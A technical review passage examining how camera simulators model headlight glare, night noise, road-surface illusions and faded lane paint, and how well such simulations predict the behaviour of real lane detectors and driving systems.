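Both pixels improve as the exposure lengthens to 20 milliseconds. At 40 milliseconds the sleeve is clearest, but the shoulder pixel is saturated. Flare degrades the shoulder pixel even before it saturates, because the scattered photons add random variation. Without them, the shoulder's ratio at 5 milliseconds would be 9.6 instead of 3.3. Software can subtract the flare's average brightness but not this noise.

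Liu and colleagues photographed a night road with the Pixel 4a in rapid succession at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds, and simulated a similar scene with a model of the phone's camera. The photographs show a cyclist in front of headlights, and the simulated images show a motorcyclist. Both riders become easier to see as the exposure lengthens, but at 40 milliseconds the flare covers a large part of them. The researchers judged the flare and the saturated areas to be very similar in extent in the two series.

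The paper describes this comparison as qualitative and does not report how far the flare extended in pixels or how much contrast it removed. The scenes differ, so the images cannot be compared pixel by pixel. The comparison shows that the model reproduces the trade-off, but not that a given headlight would hide a given lane line at the right distance.

The study also simulated a sensor designed to avoid the trade-off. Each pixel has a large light detector and a small one that is 100 times less sensitive, and the software uses the small one wherever the large one is saturated. This made the motorcyclist in the flare easier to see. Across the whole dataset, however, an object detector's average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false detections, stayed at 0.39 for cars and rose only from 0.224 to 0.244 for people. A tester looking only at these averages would miss the effect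 of glare on the few scenes where it hides someone.

### Checks against real cameras

The phone model has passed stricter tests indoors. Lyu and colleagues built a wooden box with coloured paper walls and two blocks inside, measured its light source and surfaces, and recreated it in software. They compared nearly unprocessed sensor data from the real phone with the simulation's output. In 500 uniform patches, noise increased with brightness in almost the same way in both. Blur also matched closely, in and out of focus.

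They also found that the real phone's images lost about 70% of their brightness between the centre and a point near the corner, while the lens maker's data predicted a loss of about 60%. The probable cause was a layer of tiny lenses on the sensor that the model left out. The researchers then switched to the measured values, which corrected the simulation for this phone but would not help anyone simulating a camera that has not been built.

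These measurements give good reason to trust the sensor noise in the night scenes, but they do not test headlight flare, wet asphalt or retroreflective paint. The box was also clean, small and indoors, so the measurements provide no evidence about a dirty camera behind a windscreen.

Recent validations have examined either very dim light or automotive images, but not the two together. *A 3D Simulator for Passive SPAD Imaging* (Mergaert, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated photon-counting camera at light levels down to 0.05 lux. The study compared how many pixels recorded zero, one, two or more photons in real and simulated images of a fan. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the difference was between 0.020 and 0.025 at the three dimmest levels and 0.134 at 1.85 lux. The researchers had adjusted the simulated brightness and background noise separately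 for each level, so the test shows that the model can fit such data but doesn't show that it can predict them. The camera also has only 64 × 48 pixels and works differently from those in cars.

In *SOLAS*, Jakab, Barthel and colleagues (2025) added the blur of a two-part lens to simulated images from wide-angle car cameras. Their blur patterns agreed closely with those from an established optical design program, but this compares one calculation with another. The researchers warn that the finished images are not realistic, because the simulation had already distorted them to match a different lens.

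### A bright spot added to the image

A common shortcut is to add a round, bright spot to a finished photograph. Mots'oehli, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception*, did this to dashcam images from South African suburbs to imitate glare from a low sun. For a pixel at distance *d* from the centre of the spot, the new value is

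*I*′ = *I* + β × 255 × exp(−½ (*d*/*R*)²)

with the result limited to the range from 0 to 255. The strength β is about 0.6, and the radius *R* is about 0.3 times the image diagonal. The program places the centre at random in the upper middle of the frame.

In a 1920 × 1080 image, *R* is about 660 pixels and the spot adds 153 at its centre. One radius below the centre, on the road, it adds 93. If the asphalt there has a value of 100 and the lane line 200, the asphalt rises to 193 but the line is capped at 255, so their difference falls from 100 to 62. Further away, where neither value reaches 255, the difference remains 100.

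The formula has no term for the brightness of the source, so a weak lamp and the sun would produce the same spot. It also omits exposure, so the spot keeps its strength at a shorter exposure, which would darken both real glare and the road. It leaves out dust and scratches, which determine much of the size and shape of scattering flare. The added light is perfectly smooth, while real scattered light adds photon noise.

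Mots'oehli and colleagues wanted easily produced training data for networks that clean up images, and the spot serves that purpose. Their best network restored images with added fog or flare with a root-mean-square error of about 6 brightness levels out of 255. This suggests that the added effects leave most of the information in the image. The result is weak evidence that a network could recover a road from real glare, which often completely hides the scene behind it, according to *LUCID* (2026).

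More elaborate overlays copy the streaks and rings of real flare, but Liu and colleagues point out that the software cannot calculate from an ordinary photograph how much flare to add. A headlight and a white van may both have the maximum pixel value of 255, although the headlight is thousands of times brighter. The software also adds a ready-made pattern instead of spreading light from every part of the lamp as a lens would, which is especially inaccurate for large lamps.

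Movement also makes flare harder to simulate. *Learning to Remove Lens Flare in Event Camera* (2025) notes that scattering flare changes smoothly as the light source moves, while reflective flare changes drastically and cannot be realistically interpolated from still images. A simulator that moves one fixed flare pattern across the frame as the car turns will therefore render the reflections incorrectly.

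Veiling glare lowers contrast across much of the image, so it needs a different treatment from streaks and spots. In *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply each part of the blurred image by a transmission value and then add a glare value, and both values vary across the frame. The Gaussian spot is a special case in which transmission is 1 everywhere and the glare is always round. Calculating the true values would require a complete description of the lens and its housing, and more ray tracing than the researchers consider practical for large datasets, so they trained a generative model to estimate the values from real images.

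### Which parts of the camera model matter

Exposure is one of the details that change a network's results. In *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019) trained detectors on simulated images with different exposures and measured the distance at which average precision fell to 0.5. In their dimmest scenes, which represented a very dark late afternoon, this distance was about 130 metres with the best exposure and 35 metres or less with the wrong one. In one bright scene, a shiny white car caused the simulated camera to set a short exposure, and the detector missed a red car in the shadow of a building.

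The tone curve matters when it differs between training and testing. When the researchers trained a separate detector for each tone curve, all performed about equally well. But a second study by the same group, *Neural Network Generalization* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2019), found that detectors trained with one curve often did poorly on images made with another. A driving policy under test is already trained, so if the simulated night images have a different tone curve from the policy's camera, the policy may fail because of the curve, and the tester may blame the darkness.

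Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *Camera simulation for robot simulation*, changed one component of a camera model at a time. They used laboratory images of traffic cones, which a one-sixth-scale vehicle has to detect, and street scenes from a computer game. For the laboratory images, replacing the calibrated lens distortion with an ideal pinhole camera made a large difference, as did changing the colour balance when they trained detectors on the images. A generative network that changed the appearance of the whole scene had a larger effect than most adjustments to the camera model.

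Image noise had little effect. After in-camera processing and downscaling, the noise left in the real images was less than half of one brightness level. Adding about five times as much noise had less effect than changing the colours or the lens. The researchers concluded that they could have left noise out for these tasks, but cautioned that other tasks might be more sensitive to it.

Their images show a lit laboratory and daytime streets. At night, averaging pixels leaves much more noise relative to the signal. Averaging a block of 4 × 4 pixels into one improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of four. At 10,000 electrons per pixel, this reduces the noise from 1% to 0.25% of the signal, or about a third of a level at medium brightness. At 10 electrons per pixel, the same averaging leaves noise of about 15% of the signal. Stronger averaging would remove more noise, but it would also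 blur a distant lane line into the asphalt.

Mergaert and colleagues provide direct evidence that noise models matter in very dim light. They trained classifiers entirely on simulated images of handwritten digits, then tested them on 64 printed digits that the real photon-counting camera recorded. The full noise model included dark counts, which are false detections that occur without any light.

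| Noise model used in training | Correct at 1.85 lux | Correct at 0.40 lux | Correct at 0.15 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 62 of 64 | 62 of 64 | 60 of 64 |
| Dark counts equal in all pixels | 60 | 61 | 47 |
| No dark counts | 55 | 40 | 21 |

All of these classifiers scored between 61 and 63 on simulated images made with their own noise model, so the fault appeared only on the real recordings. The exact figures do not apply to a car camera, where read noise matters more.

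### The cost of physical accuracy

All of these results concern images or perception, and none of the experiments had a policy drive using the rendered images. Computing time is one obstacle to such closed-loop tests, which need each frame within about 33 milliseconds. Lyu and colleagues needed 15 hours on a 40-core computer to render one 12-megapixel view of their box, and expected newer software and a graphics card to cut that to about an hour and a half. ISETHDR's light groups let a tester change the lighting without rendering again, but only from the original camera position, and the released scenes are static.

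A faster option is to render the scene in a game engine and then apply a calibrated camera model. *TaCOS* (Yan and Dansereau, 2024) adds noise measured from a real camera to Unreal Engine images, using a formula that adjusts the noise for exposure and gain. On a grey test chart, the simulated noise matched the real camera's. The simulation and physical tests also ranked three cameras in the same order by how well software could track details between frames, but the simulation overestimated how many details each camera would track. The tests used controlled lighting, and the model assumes a lens without distortion or colour fringing. The method can add noise to night images fast enough for driving tests, but glare needs a separate lens model.

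## Cracks, shadows and reflections that resemble lane lines

A lane detector can fail even on a bright, sharp image if something on the road looks like a lane line, such as a repaired crack or the shadow of a fence. In *LanEvil*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of such patterns, which they call environmental illusions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended it to vision-language models as LanEvil++ in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*.

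### Editing the scene before rendering

The researchers describe a road scene by its static objects *S*, its moving objects *X* and its conditions *C*, such as weather and light. The CARLA simulator renders these into an image, *I* = *R*(*S*, *X*, *C*). To create an illusion, they change one of the three and render again. They can put a crack in the road surface, add a cyclist, or lower the sun until a fence's shadow reaches the lane. The pattern then stays consistent as the car moves, as other changes to a simulated scene do.

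| Group | Types | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | Adds false lines |
| Traffic obstruction | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | Hides true lines |
| Shadow | Street lamps, fences, railings, overhead wires | Adds false lines |
| Reflection | Sunlight, street lamps, vehicles | Hides true lines or other vehicles |

Some of the false lines in the shadow group are bright. Sunlight passing between the bars of a railing leaves strips on the road with much the same shape and colour as lane markings, and the gaps between the shadows of two wires can look similar. Reflections of street lamps can also look like paint, because the lamps are white or yellow. The 14 types do not include worn paint, which makes a true line fainter without adding or covering anything.

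The benchmark has 94 scenes and 90,292 images. The training set has 40,000 images, all without illusions. The test set has 14,251 images without illusions and 36,041 with them, almost half of which show reflections. Each type of illusion has five severity levels. The benchmark also includes 1,596 six-frame video clips for vision-language models, with 41,855 questions and reference answers.

### Losses for lane detectors

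Zhang and colleagues trained seven lane detectors on the clean simulated images and scored them on accuracy and F1. Accuracy is the share of lane-line points that a detector places correctly, which usually means within 20 pixels, the limit used here. The F1 score combines missed lines and false lines, and counts a line as found only if more than 85% of its points are correct. The table gives the average drops in both scores, in percentage points.

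| Group | Loss in accuracy | Loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2.59 | 3.92 |
| Traffic obstruction | 2.96 | 7.20 |
| Shadow | 7.20 | 12.80 |
| Reflection | 6.95 | 13.39 |
| Overall | 5.27 | 10.49 |

Shadows reduced accuracy the most, but reflections reduced F1 slightly more than shadows did. F1 falls faster because a line counts as detected only if its share of correct points reaches a threshold. If that share drops from 90% to 80%, which is below the threshold, accuracy on that line falls by ten percentage points, but the whole line counts as missed in F1.

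The detectors lost 2.51 points of accuracy at the lowest severity level and 19.07 at the highest. The overall average loss is close to the lower figure, so mild cases probably make up most of the test set.

A smaller loss also does not mean a detector is better. GANet lost the most accuracy, 7.53 points, and SCNN the least, 4.05. But GANet was more accurate with illusions (80.6%) than SCNN was without them (69.4%).

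In a small additional test, the researchers combined illusions from two groups in the same scene. GANet's average loss rose to 8.9 points, much less than the sum of two separate losses. With shadow and reflection together, the loss was 9.2 points, slightly below GANet's loss from either group alone in the main test. Each combination had only 100 images, so differences between the image sets may explain this.

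None of these figures measures how far a car would move sideways. When Sato and Chen connected detectors to a simulated lane-centring system on undisturbed roads, the car drifted about 0.2 metres from the lane centre with both a 93% accurate detector and a 78% accurate one.

### Text scores for vision-language models

The benchmark includes four vision-language models: DriveLM, Dolphins and two versions of OmniDrive. They answer questions in words about a driving scene, its objects, the lane markings and the right driving action. The GPT score is ChatGPT's rating of how well each answer agreed in meaning with the reference answer. The Language score combines formulas that mostly compare wording.

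On average, the GPT score fell by only 2.03 points and the Language score by 0.75. Shadows, the group on which the detectors were least accurate, reduced the GPT score by only 0.56 points. Traffic obstruction had the largest effect, averaging about 3.3 points across the four models. At the highest severity level, the average GPT loss reached 9.11 points.

The scales measure different things, so these losses do not show that the language models perceive lanes more reliably than the detectors. If the reference answer is "keep to the left of the solid line" and a model answers "keep to the right of the solid line", seven of the eight words match, but the car would go to the wrong side. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) similarly criticizes text-similarity scores for rewarding agreement with the reference wording over the quality of the answer.

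Rating answers by meaning does not fully solve the problem. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked models driving questions with clear, corrupted and completely black images. On planning questions, DriveLM's GPT score was 68.7 with clear images, 67.6 with corrupted ones and 65.2 with black ones. Dolphins scored 52.9 with clear images and 61.0 with black ones. The models could often guess a plausible answer from the question and general knowledge. Some scores did depend on the image, and when DriveLM had to predict how other objects would move, its score fell from 44.3 with clear images to 4.7 with black ones.

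Guessing may be especially easy in LanEvil++ because Zhang and colleagues deliberately put cues about the illusion in the questions. They also write that they fine-tuned the models on LanEvil++, although all of its video clips are test material. If they used those clips, they trained and tested the models on the same scenes.

Even correct answers may have little connection with driving. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about what affects a car's behaviour, such as whether it would still proceed if the light were red. It also compared the models' planned paths with reference paths for the changed scenes. Across the models, answer accuracy had no statistical correlation with path accuracy. The LanEvil++ text scores, which measure how illusions affect a model's answers, therefore give little evidence of how illusions affect a car.

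### Closed-loop runs with openpilot, Apollo and LMDrive

The researchers also tested complete driving systems in the edited scenes. They connected openpilot to CARLA, chose two types of illusion from each group, and ran each of the eight cases five times. The car started 5 to 10 metres before the illusion, with a speed limit of 45 mph. A run or frame counted as a failure if the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. They used the same measure for LMDrive, a vision-language model that drives in closed loop.

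The 2024 study also tested Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo stops when a lane line is in its way, so the researchers counted the cases in which it stopped.

| System | Condition | Wrong action | How often with illusions | How often without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot | Road damage | Moved over 0.285 m sideways | 92.31% of frames | No figure given |
| openpilot | Tyre marks | Hit a wall | One case described | No figure given |
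| Apollo | Eight cases | Stopped | 6 of 8 cases | No figure given |
| LMDrive | Eight cases | Moved over 0.285 m sideways | 77.5% | 11.25% |
| LMDrive | Light through a railing | Hit the roadside | One case described | No figure given |

In the tyre-mark case, openpilot misread the lane in nearly every frame. The researchers also report that its failure rate rose with driving time for every type of illusion, but in the main text they give a percentage only for road damage.

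The failure threshold is strict. A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so it can fail the test while well inside its lane. At 45 mph, or 20 metres per second, an error in direction of about a third of a degree is enough to fail. The 92.31% is the share of frames that fail this test, not the rate at which cars crash or leave the lane. Successive frames from one run are also not independent trials.

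Without openpilot's failure rate on the same roads when undamaged, nobody can tell how many of its failures the road damage caused. The software can drive badly in simulation for other reasons. *Lao Siji* uses a simulator built from real recordings. In a test there that was not about visual illusions, the standard openpilot model scored zero in 247 runs, and in 132 of those it left the road or the route.

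The LMDrive result is stronger because it includes the undisturbed scenes. The failure rate rose from 11.25% in those scenes to 77.5% in the disturbed ones, far too much to dismiss as ordinary drift. However, it is unclear what the percentages count. Eight cases with five runs each make 40 runs, and 77.5% of 40 is 31, but 11.25% of 40 is 4.5. The researchers may have counted frames or used a different number of undisturbed runs.

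One of LMDrive's crashes also involved the shadow group, which had the least effect on the text scores of the four language models that answered questions. LMDrive was not one of those four, so the comparison is indirect, but it is still a reason not to treat a stable text score as evidence of stable driving.

### Transfer between simulated and real images

Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways whether their images resemble real roads. In 2024, they trained the detector LaneATT on different images and tested it on three datasets of real roads. The table gives its F1 scores.

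| Real test set | Trained on real images | Trained on simulated images | Simulated, then 100 real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 96.77 | 91.56 | 94.23 |
| CULane | 76.68 | 69.32 | 73.98 |
| LLAMAS | 93.74 | 89.15 | 92.58 |

Training only in simulation lowered performance by 4.6 to 7.4 points, and adding a hundred real images recovered more than half of that loss. The simulated lanes evidently contain most of the information a detector needs to find real lanes.

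The detectors trained on real images scored only 48 to 58 on the simulated test set. This set is difficult because most of its images contain illusions. But further training on clean simulated images raised the scores by 9 to 15 points, so the simulated appearance of the roads also made the set harder for them.

The researchers also asked 100 people to rate the naturalness of 150 simulated and 150 real images on a five-point scale, after viewing each for three seconds. The simulated images averaged 3.89 and the real ones 3.98. This is evidence of realism but not of fidelity, because none of the tests measured properties such as the contrast of a shadow or the sharpness of its edge.

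The 2024 study came closest to testing the illusions themselves. The researchers drove the same highways and city streets repeatedly, selected 1,400 real images that showed the 14 types, and compared them with images of normal conditions. The next table shows how much accuracy two versions of LaneATT lost.

| Group | Loss on simulated images | Loss on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2.43 | 7.48 |
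| Traffic obstruction | 2.66 | 8.61 |
| Shadow | 6.59 | 13.55 |
| Reflection | 7.59 | 12.84 |

Shadows and reflections did the most harm on both simulated and real images, but all the losses were larger on the real images, by a factor of between 1.7 and 3.2. The comparison is imperfect because the detector for the real images was a larger version trained on real highways, and the researchers had picked out images with visible illusions, while the simulated set probably contained many mild ones. Still, if any of the difference is due to the simulation, it suggests that simulated tests understate the losses.

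Light on the road can also mislead a lane-keeping system in a real car. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) examines bright strips inside a shadow, like those made by light through a railing. Such strips misled openpilot in CARLA and caused a real car with an openpilot device to leave its lane. The researchers had searched for patterns that would fool the detectors, so the experiment shows that the error is possible on a real road but not how often ordinary shadows cause it.

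### Small vehicles on a model road

For their 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt four simulated routes on a tabletop model road. They used adjustable lamps to cast shadows and textured patches to imitate road damage. They compared 50 frames taken at matching positions in the simulation and on the model road. LaneATT had an average accuracy of 71.1% in simulation and 69.6% on the model road. Dolphins had GPT scores of 72.8 and 71.4. The researchers conclude that the models perform consistently in both settings.

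Similar accuracy does not show that a shadow causes the same loss in both. The loss is the difference between accuracy without the shadow and accuracy with it, so the comparison needs four numbers. Suppose half of the frames contain a shadow. These invented figures produce nearly the same averages as the experiment:

| | Without shadow | With shadow | Average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 76% | 66% | 71% | 10 points |
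| Model road | 71% | 68% | 69.5% | 3 points |

On the straight route, the averages are 72.4% and 70.9%, a difference of 1.5 points, but the shadow does more than three times as much damage in the simulation. The opposite could equally be true. The researchers report averages for each route but do not separate frames with and without illusions.

In the driving tests, a JetBot, a small two-wheeled robot, used LaneATT to find the lane centre, and a four-wheeled LIMO used vision-language models. Each vehicle drove every route ten times with illusions and ten times without. A run succeeded if the vehicle finished without a collision.

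| Vehicle | Successful runs without illusions | Successful runs with illusions |
|---|---|---|
| JetBot | 32 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| LIMO | 23 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The illusions clearly affected driving, although LIMO already failed in almost half of the normal runs. The size of the effect also depends on the controller. A full-size car steers in much finer steps than JetBot, whose software chose only between left, straight and right every half second. A small shift in the detected lane centre could therefore change JetBot's command completely.

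The researchers did not test the same vehicles and controllers in simulation, so their results show a loss on the model road but not whether the simulator would have predicted its size. Other researchers have driven the same lane-keeping network on both a simulated and a physical track, which allows that comparison.

### Training against misleading patches

Zhang and colleagues also developed a defence. For lane detectors, it takes images on which the detector does poorly and maps the regions that most influence the output. It cuts out influential regions that contain no lane line, along with regions the detector largely ignores, and blends them into other training images. This gives the detector more examples of misleading patches to learn from. For vision-language models, the defence adds an optimised text prefix to the question to direct the model towards factors affecting the road.

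The illusions lowered the accuracy of two detectors by 5.32 and 4.44 points. Training with the blending method produced an average gain of 4.23 points, nearly as large as the loss, while other common training methods added 1.24. An earlier version of the blending method added 3.76 points in 2024.

For DriveLM and Dolphins, the combined defence raised the GPT score by 3.82 points. The illusions had lowered the two models' scores by only 2.38 and 1.39 points, so the defence must have done more than undo their effect. It may have helped the models describe roads better in general, or produce answers closer to what ChatGPT rates highly. The researchers report no closed-loop runs with the defence, so its effect on steering is unknown.

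## Faded paint, measured and modelled

Worn paint makes real lane lines harder to see, unlike cracks and shadows, which add false ones. Paint flakes off and exposes the asphalt, dirt darkens the paint that remains, and tyres dislodge the small glass beads that make a line shine in headlights. Road engineers measure these losses with instruments, so a tester can set the severity of simulated fading in physical units instead of by eye.

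### How engineers measure a line

The daytime luminance coefficient, Qd, describes how bright a line looks in diffuse light, such as that from an overcast sky. It is the line's luminance towards the driver divided by the light falling on the line. The equivalent for headlights is retroreflectivity, RL. *Impact of Road Marking Retroreflectivity on Machine Vision in Dry Conditions* (Babić, Babić and colleagues, 2022) defines RL as luminance towards the observer divided by the illuminance on a surface that directly faces the lamp. Both are measured in millicandelas per lux per square metre (mcd/lx/m²). The standard measurement represents a point 30 metres ahead of the car, where the headlight beam meets the road at 1.24° and the driver's line of sight meets it at 2.29°.

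A camera needs contrast between the line and the road, so engineers measure the asphalt too. The contrast ratio is the line's value divided by the asphalt's. Some researchers use Weber contrast, which is the same ratio minus one.

For the TU Delft master's thesis *Impact of improved lane marking properties*, den Otter (2023) measured an old painted line and three new lines on a Dutch test track. The night ratios in the table are the average retroreflectivity of each line divided by that of the asphalt beside it.

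| Line | Qd | RL, dry | RL, wet | Contrast ratio by day | Contrast ratio in headlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old white paint | 104 | 32 | 18 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| New sprayed plastic | 251 | 786 | 371 | 4.4 | 37 |
| New tape | 285 | 653 | 289 | 5.7 | 36 |
| New all-weather tape | 224 | 1,614 | 1,026 | 4.3 | 101 |

The new lines are four to six times as bright as the asphalt by day, but 36 to 101 times as bright in headlights. The difference comes from the beads, which act as lenses that focus light on the material behind them and send much of it back the way it came. A film of water changes how the light bends, so ordinary glass beads send little of it back when wet. The all-weather tape contains ceramic beads that bend light more strongly, and it kept nearly two-thirds of its retroreflectivity when wet, while the other new lines kept less than half.

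### A fading model for daylight

The simplest model treats a worn line as a mixture of paint and bare asphalt. If paint covers a fraction *c* of the line, the average reflectance is

*B* = *c* × *P* + (1 − *c*) × *A*

where *P* is the reflectance of the paint and *A* that of the asphalt. With *P* = 0.5 and *A* = 0.1, the results are:

| Paint coverage | Reflectance of the line | Contrast ratio |
|---|---|---|
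| 100% | 0.50 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 3 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 1.8 |

A tester can apply this in a simulator by blending the paint texture with the asphalt texture. Den Otter quotes European Road Federation guidance that a daytime ratio of 3 appears sufficient for machine detection and a ratio of 4 is more reliable. The half-worn line would therefore only just pass.

Detection can deteriorate much faster than contrast as lane markings fade. In *Evaluating the impact of lane marking quality*, Formosa, Quddus and colleagues (2023) altered the lines on a closed motorway facility and tested a car's lane departure warning system. It was accurate more than 95% of the time with lines faded by 50%, but only 54% of the time with lines faded by 75%. If the fading percentages mean lost paint coverage, the model gives contrast ratios of 3 and 2. A tester would need several levels of fading between 50% and 75%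 to find where a system starts to fail.

The model also calculates only average reflectance. A line with 50% coverage may be evenly worn, or it may have lost all its paint on every second metre. Both have the same average, but a detector may find one and miss the other, so a realistic texture needs a pattern of wear as well as a coverage figure.

### Why the same model fails at night

The mixture model gives the line one reflectance, regardless of where the light comes from. This is reasonable under an overcast sky, but headlights strike the road at a very shallow angle. A flat, matt surface 30 metres away intercepts only sin 1.24°, or 2.2%, of the light that a surface facing the lamp would receive. It then scatters that light in all directions. Its retroreflectivity in mcd/lx/m² is

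RL = 1,000 × (reflectance / π) × sin 1.24°

which gives 3.4 for paint with a reflectance of 0.5 and 0.7 for asphalt with a reflectance of 0.1. The contrast ratio is still 5, as in daylight. The new lines on den Otter's track measured between 653 and 1,614, so a simulator with purely matt paint would render a new line at this distance about 200 to 500 times too dark. Such a dark line also produces few photons, and noise then hides more of it.

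A simulator of this kind would also misrepresent wear. Den Otter's old line had about half the daytime contrast ratio of the new sprayed plastic, but only about a twentieth of its ratio in headlights. Part of this gap comes from the difference in material. Den Otter describes the old line as plain, flat paint, which may never have reflected much light back to the car. The comparison shows that a line's daytime brightness is a poor guide to its brightness at night, but it doesn't show how a single line ages.

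A tester can check a simulator by placing a virtual car 30 metres from a painted patch, switching on the headlights, and dividing the patch's luminance by the illuminance from the lamps. A value near 3 means the simulated paint is matt, while a value in the hundreds means the simulator includes the effect of beads. The check matters for studies such as *SimLKAS*, a simulation framework for lane keeping in which street lights and headlight settings strongly influenced performance at night. If simulated lines don't reflect headlight beams back towards the car as real ones do, the simulator may exaggerate how much the car depends on street lights.

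### A night on Croatian roads

To find out how much retroreflectivity a camera needs, Babić and colleagues drove two vehicles along 120.8 kilometres of rural road on one dry, clear night in September 2020. One carried a retroreflectometer and the other a Mobileye 630, a commercial driver-assistance camera. The camera rated its detection of the middle line from 0 (nothing detected) to 3 (high confidence). The researchers excluded stretches with street lighting and averaged both sets of readings over 50-metre intervals, which gave 2,150 intervals.

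Of the intervals that were well detected (level 2 or 3), 95% had a retroreflectivity above 54.5 mcd/lx/m².

| | RL below 54.5 | RL of 54.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 294 | 1,856 |
| Detected at level 2 or 3 | 89 (30%) | 1,695 (91%) |
| Detected at level 0 or 1 | 205 (70%) | 161 (9%) |

For level 3 alone, the threshold was 88.5. Since the conditions were nearly ideal, the researchers recommended a minimum of 100. Retroreflectivity above that barely increased the distance at which the camera detected the line. The median distance was 22 metres for lines below 100 and between 43 and 44 metres for each of the brighter groups. At 80 km/h, those distances give one and two seconds of warning respectively.

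The 95% is the share of well-detected intervals that lie above the threshold. It does not mean that the camera detects 95% of lines above the threshold. The calculated threshold therefore depends on the paint on these roads as well as on the camera. If crews had repainted most of the route with brighter lines, it would have risen even with the same camera.

A more serious problem with using these results for faded lines is that the retroreflectometer recorded zero in 12.6% of the intervals, or about 271. Only about 23 of the 294 intervals below the threshold can therefore have had a reading above zero. Even bare asphalt returned 13 to 27 mcd/lx/m² on den Otter's track, so many of the zeros probably mean that the instrument found no line to measure. But the camera detected a line well in at least 66 of the intervals that read zero, which suggests that the instrument sometimes missed lines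 that were there. The study is good evidence that lines above 100 usually suffice on a dark, dry road, but it has very little data on lines that are present and badly worn.

### Image contrast on a German motorway

A commercial camera's confidence rating does not show which properties of the image produced it. Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues (2025), in *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques*, avoided this problem by measuring the images. They drove along nine 100-metre segments of a German motorway by day and by night, on dry and on damp or wet surfaces, and took a picture every ten metres. They marked by hand the pixels of the line between 10 and 30 metres ahead, then calculated the line's contrast with the road beside it.

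The table shows their results for flat white lines on dry roads. All contrasts are Weber contrasts.

| Line | RL | Contrast in night images | Qd contrast | Contrast in day images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid, S2 | 531 | 8.31 | 1.21 | 0.81 |
| Solid, S3 | 374 | 8.58 | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| Dashed, D1 | 296 | 5.28 | 2.75 | 0.55 |
| Solid, S1 | 111 | 3.76 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Dashed, D3 | 40 | 1.99 | 2.22 | 0.60 |
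| Dashed, D2 | 38 | 1.98 | 2.35 | 0.54 |

At night, contrast in the images rose with retroreflectivity. For flat lines, retroreflectivity accounted for 91% of the variation in contrast on a dry road and 78% on a wet one. For lines with a raised texture, the figures were 76% and 78%. These relationships are strong but rest on only six flat and eight textured lines.

By day, flat lines with more contrast according to Qd, the standard measure, had less contrast in the camera images, and textured lines showed no significant relationship. Biermeier and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the lines had already reached the camera's maximum pixel value, so brighter paint could not look any brighter. The dimmest line they tested had a Qd of 124, while German guidelines recommend renewal at 104, so Qd may still predict detection for more faded paint.

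Line type may also have contributed. The three flat lines with the highest Qd contrast were all dashed, 15 centimetres wide and on the left of the lane. The other three were solid, 30 centimetres wide and on the right. The researchers slightly blurred every image before measuring it, which reduces the contrast of a narrow line more than that of a wide one.

The day results mean that simulating faded paint requires an accurate camera model as well as a correct paint texture. The instrument measured line D1 as 3.75 times as bright as the asphalt, but in the images it was only 1.55 times as bright. The simulated camera's exposure and tone curve therefore determine how much of a given loss of paint is visible to the detector.

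Contrast also omits the rest of the road. Biermeier and colleagues calculated a second measure from the edges in each image. They found the highest edge-strength threshold that kept 80% of the line's edges, and divided it by the threshold that removed 99% of all other edges. A result above 1 means a single threshold can keep at least 80% of the line's edges while removing at least 99% of the others.

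| Average for flat white lines | Dry night | Wet night | Dry day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.98 | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| Edge measure | 22.5 | 1.2 | 6.0 |

A wet night scores better than a dry day on contrast, but the dry day scores about five times better on edges, because water blurs the line and reflections from traffic signs add false edges. A test that fades a line in an otherwise clean scene leaves out these false edges. The study didn't run a lane detector, so its results describe the information available in the image, not how often a car would find the line.

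### Repainted roads in Connecticut

Repainting a road and driving it again should show the effect of wear more directly. Shaon, Orlova and Jackson (2024) tried this with eight production cars on public roads in *Automated Vehicle and Pavement Marking Evaluation in Connecticut*. They used the symbols on each car's dashboard to tell whether it had detected the lines. Delayed roadworks, lost GPS signals and poor video limited the comparison, and they analysed only five of the cars.

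Overall, detection had no apparent relationship to the lines' retroreflectivity, width, colour or contrast. But it improved on one stretch of Route 12, where repainting raised retroreflectivity from 50–100 to 150–200 for the centre line and 250–300 for the edge line. One car's failures to detect the left line fell from 114 to 49 per thousand observations by day, and another car's failures fell from 91 to 36 at night.

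The second car, which the researchers call Vehicle 5, also drove three other repainted sites at night. The table gives its failures per thousand observations.

| Site | Left line, before | Left line, after | Right line, before | Right line, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 12, Killingly and Putnam | 91 | 36 | 62 | 31 |
| Route 12, Plainfield | 16 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Route 164 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Route 2A, first run | 84 | 127 | 68 | 65 |
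| Route 2A, second run | 48 | 127 | 48 | 65 |

Detection improved on both parts of Route 12, worsened on Route 164 and mostly worsened on Route 2A. The two rows for Route 2A use different runs from before repainting but the same run from afterwards. Ordinary variation between runs was also large. On Route 2A by day, before any repainting, the same car's failures on the left line rose from 61 per thousand in June to 161 in August. That rise is larger than the improvement on Route 12, so the study does not show how much of that improvement came from the paint.

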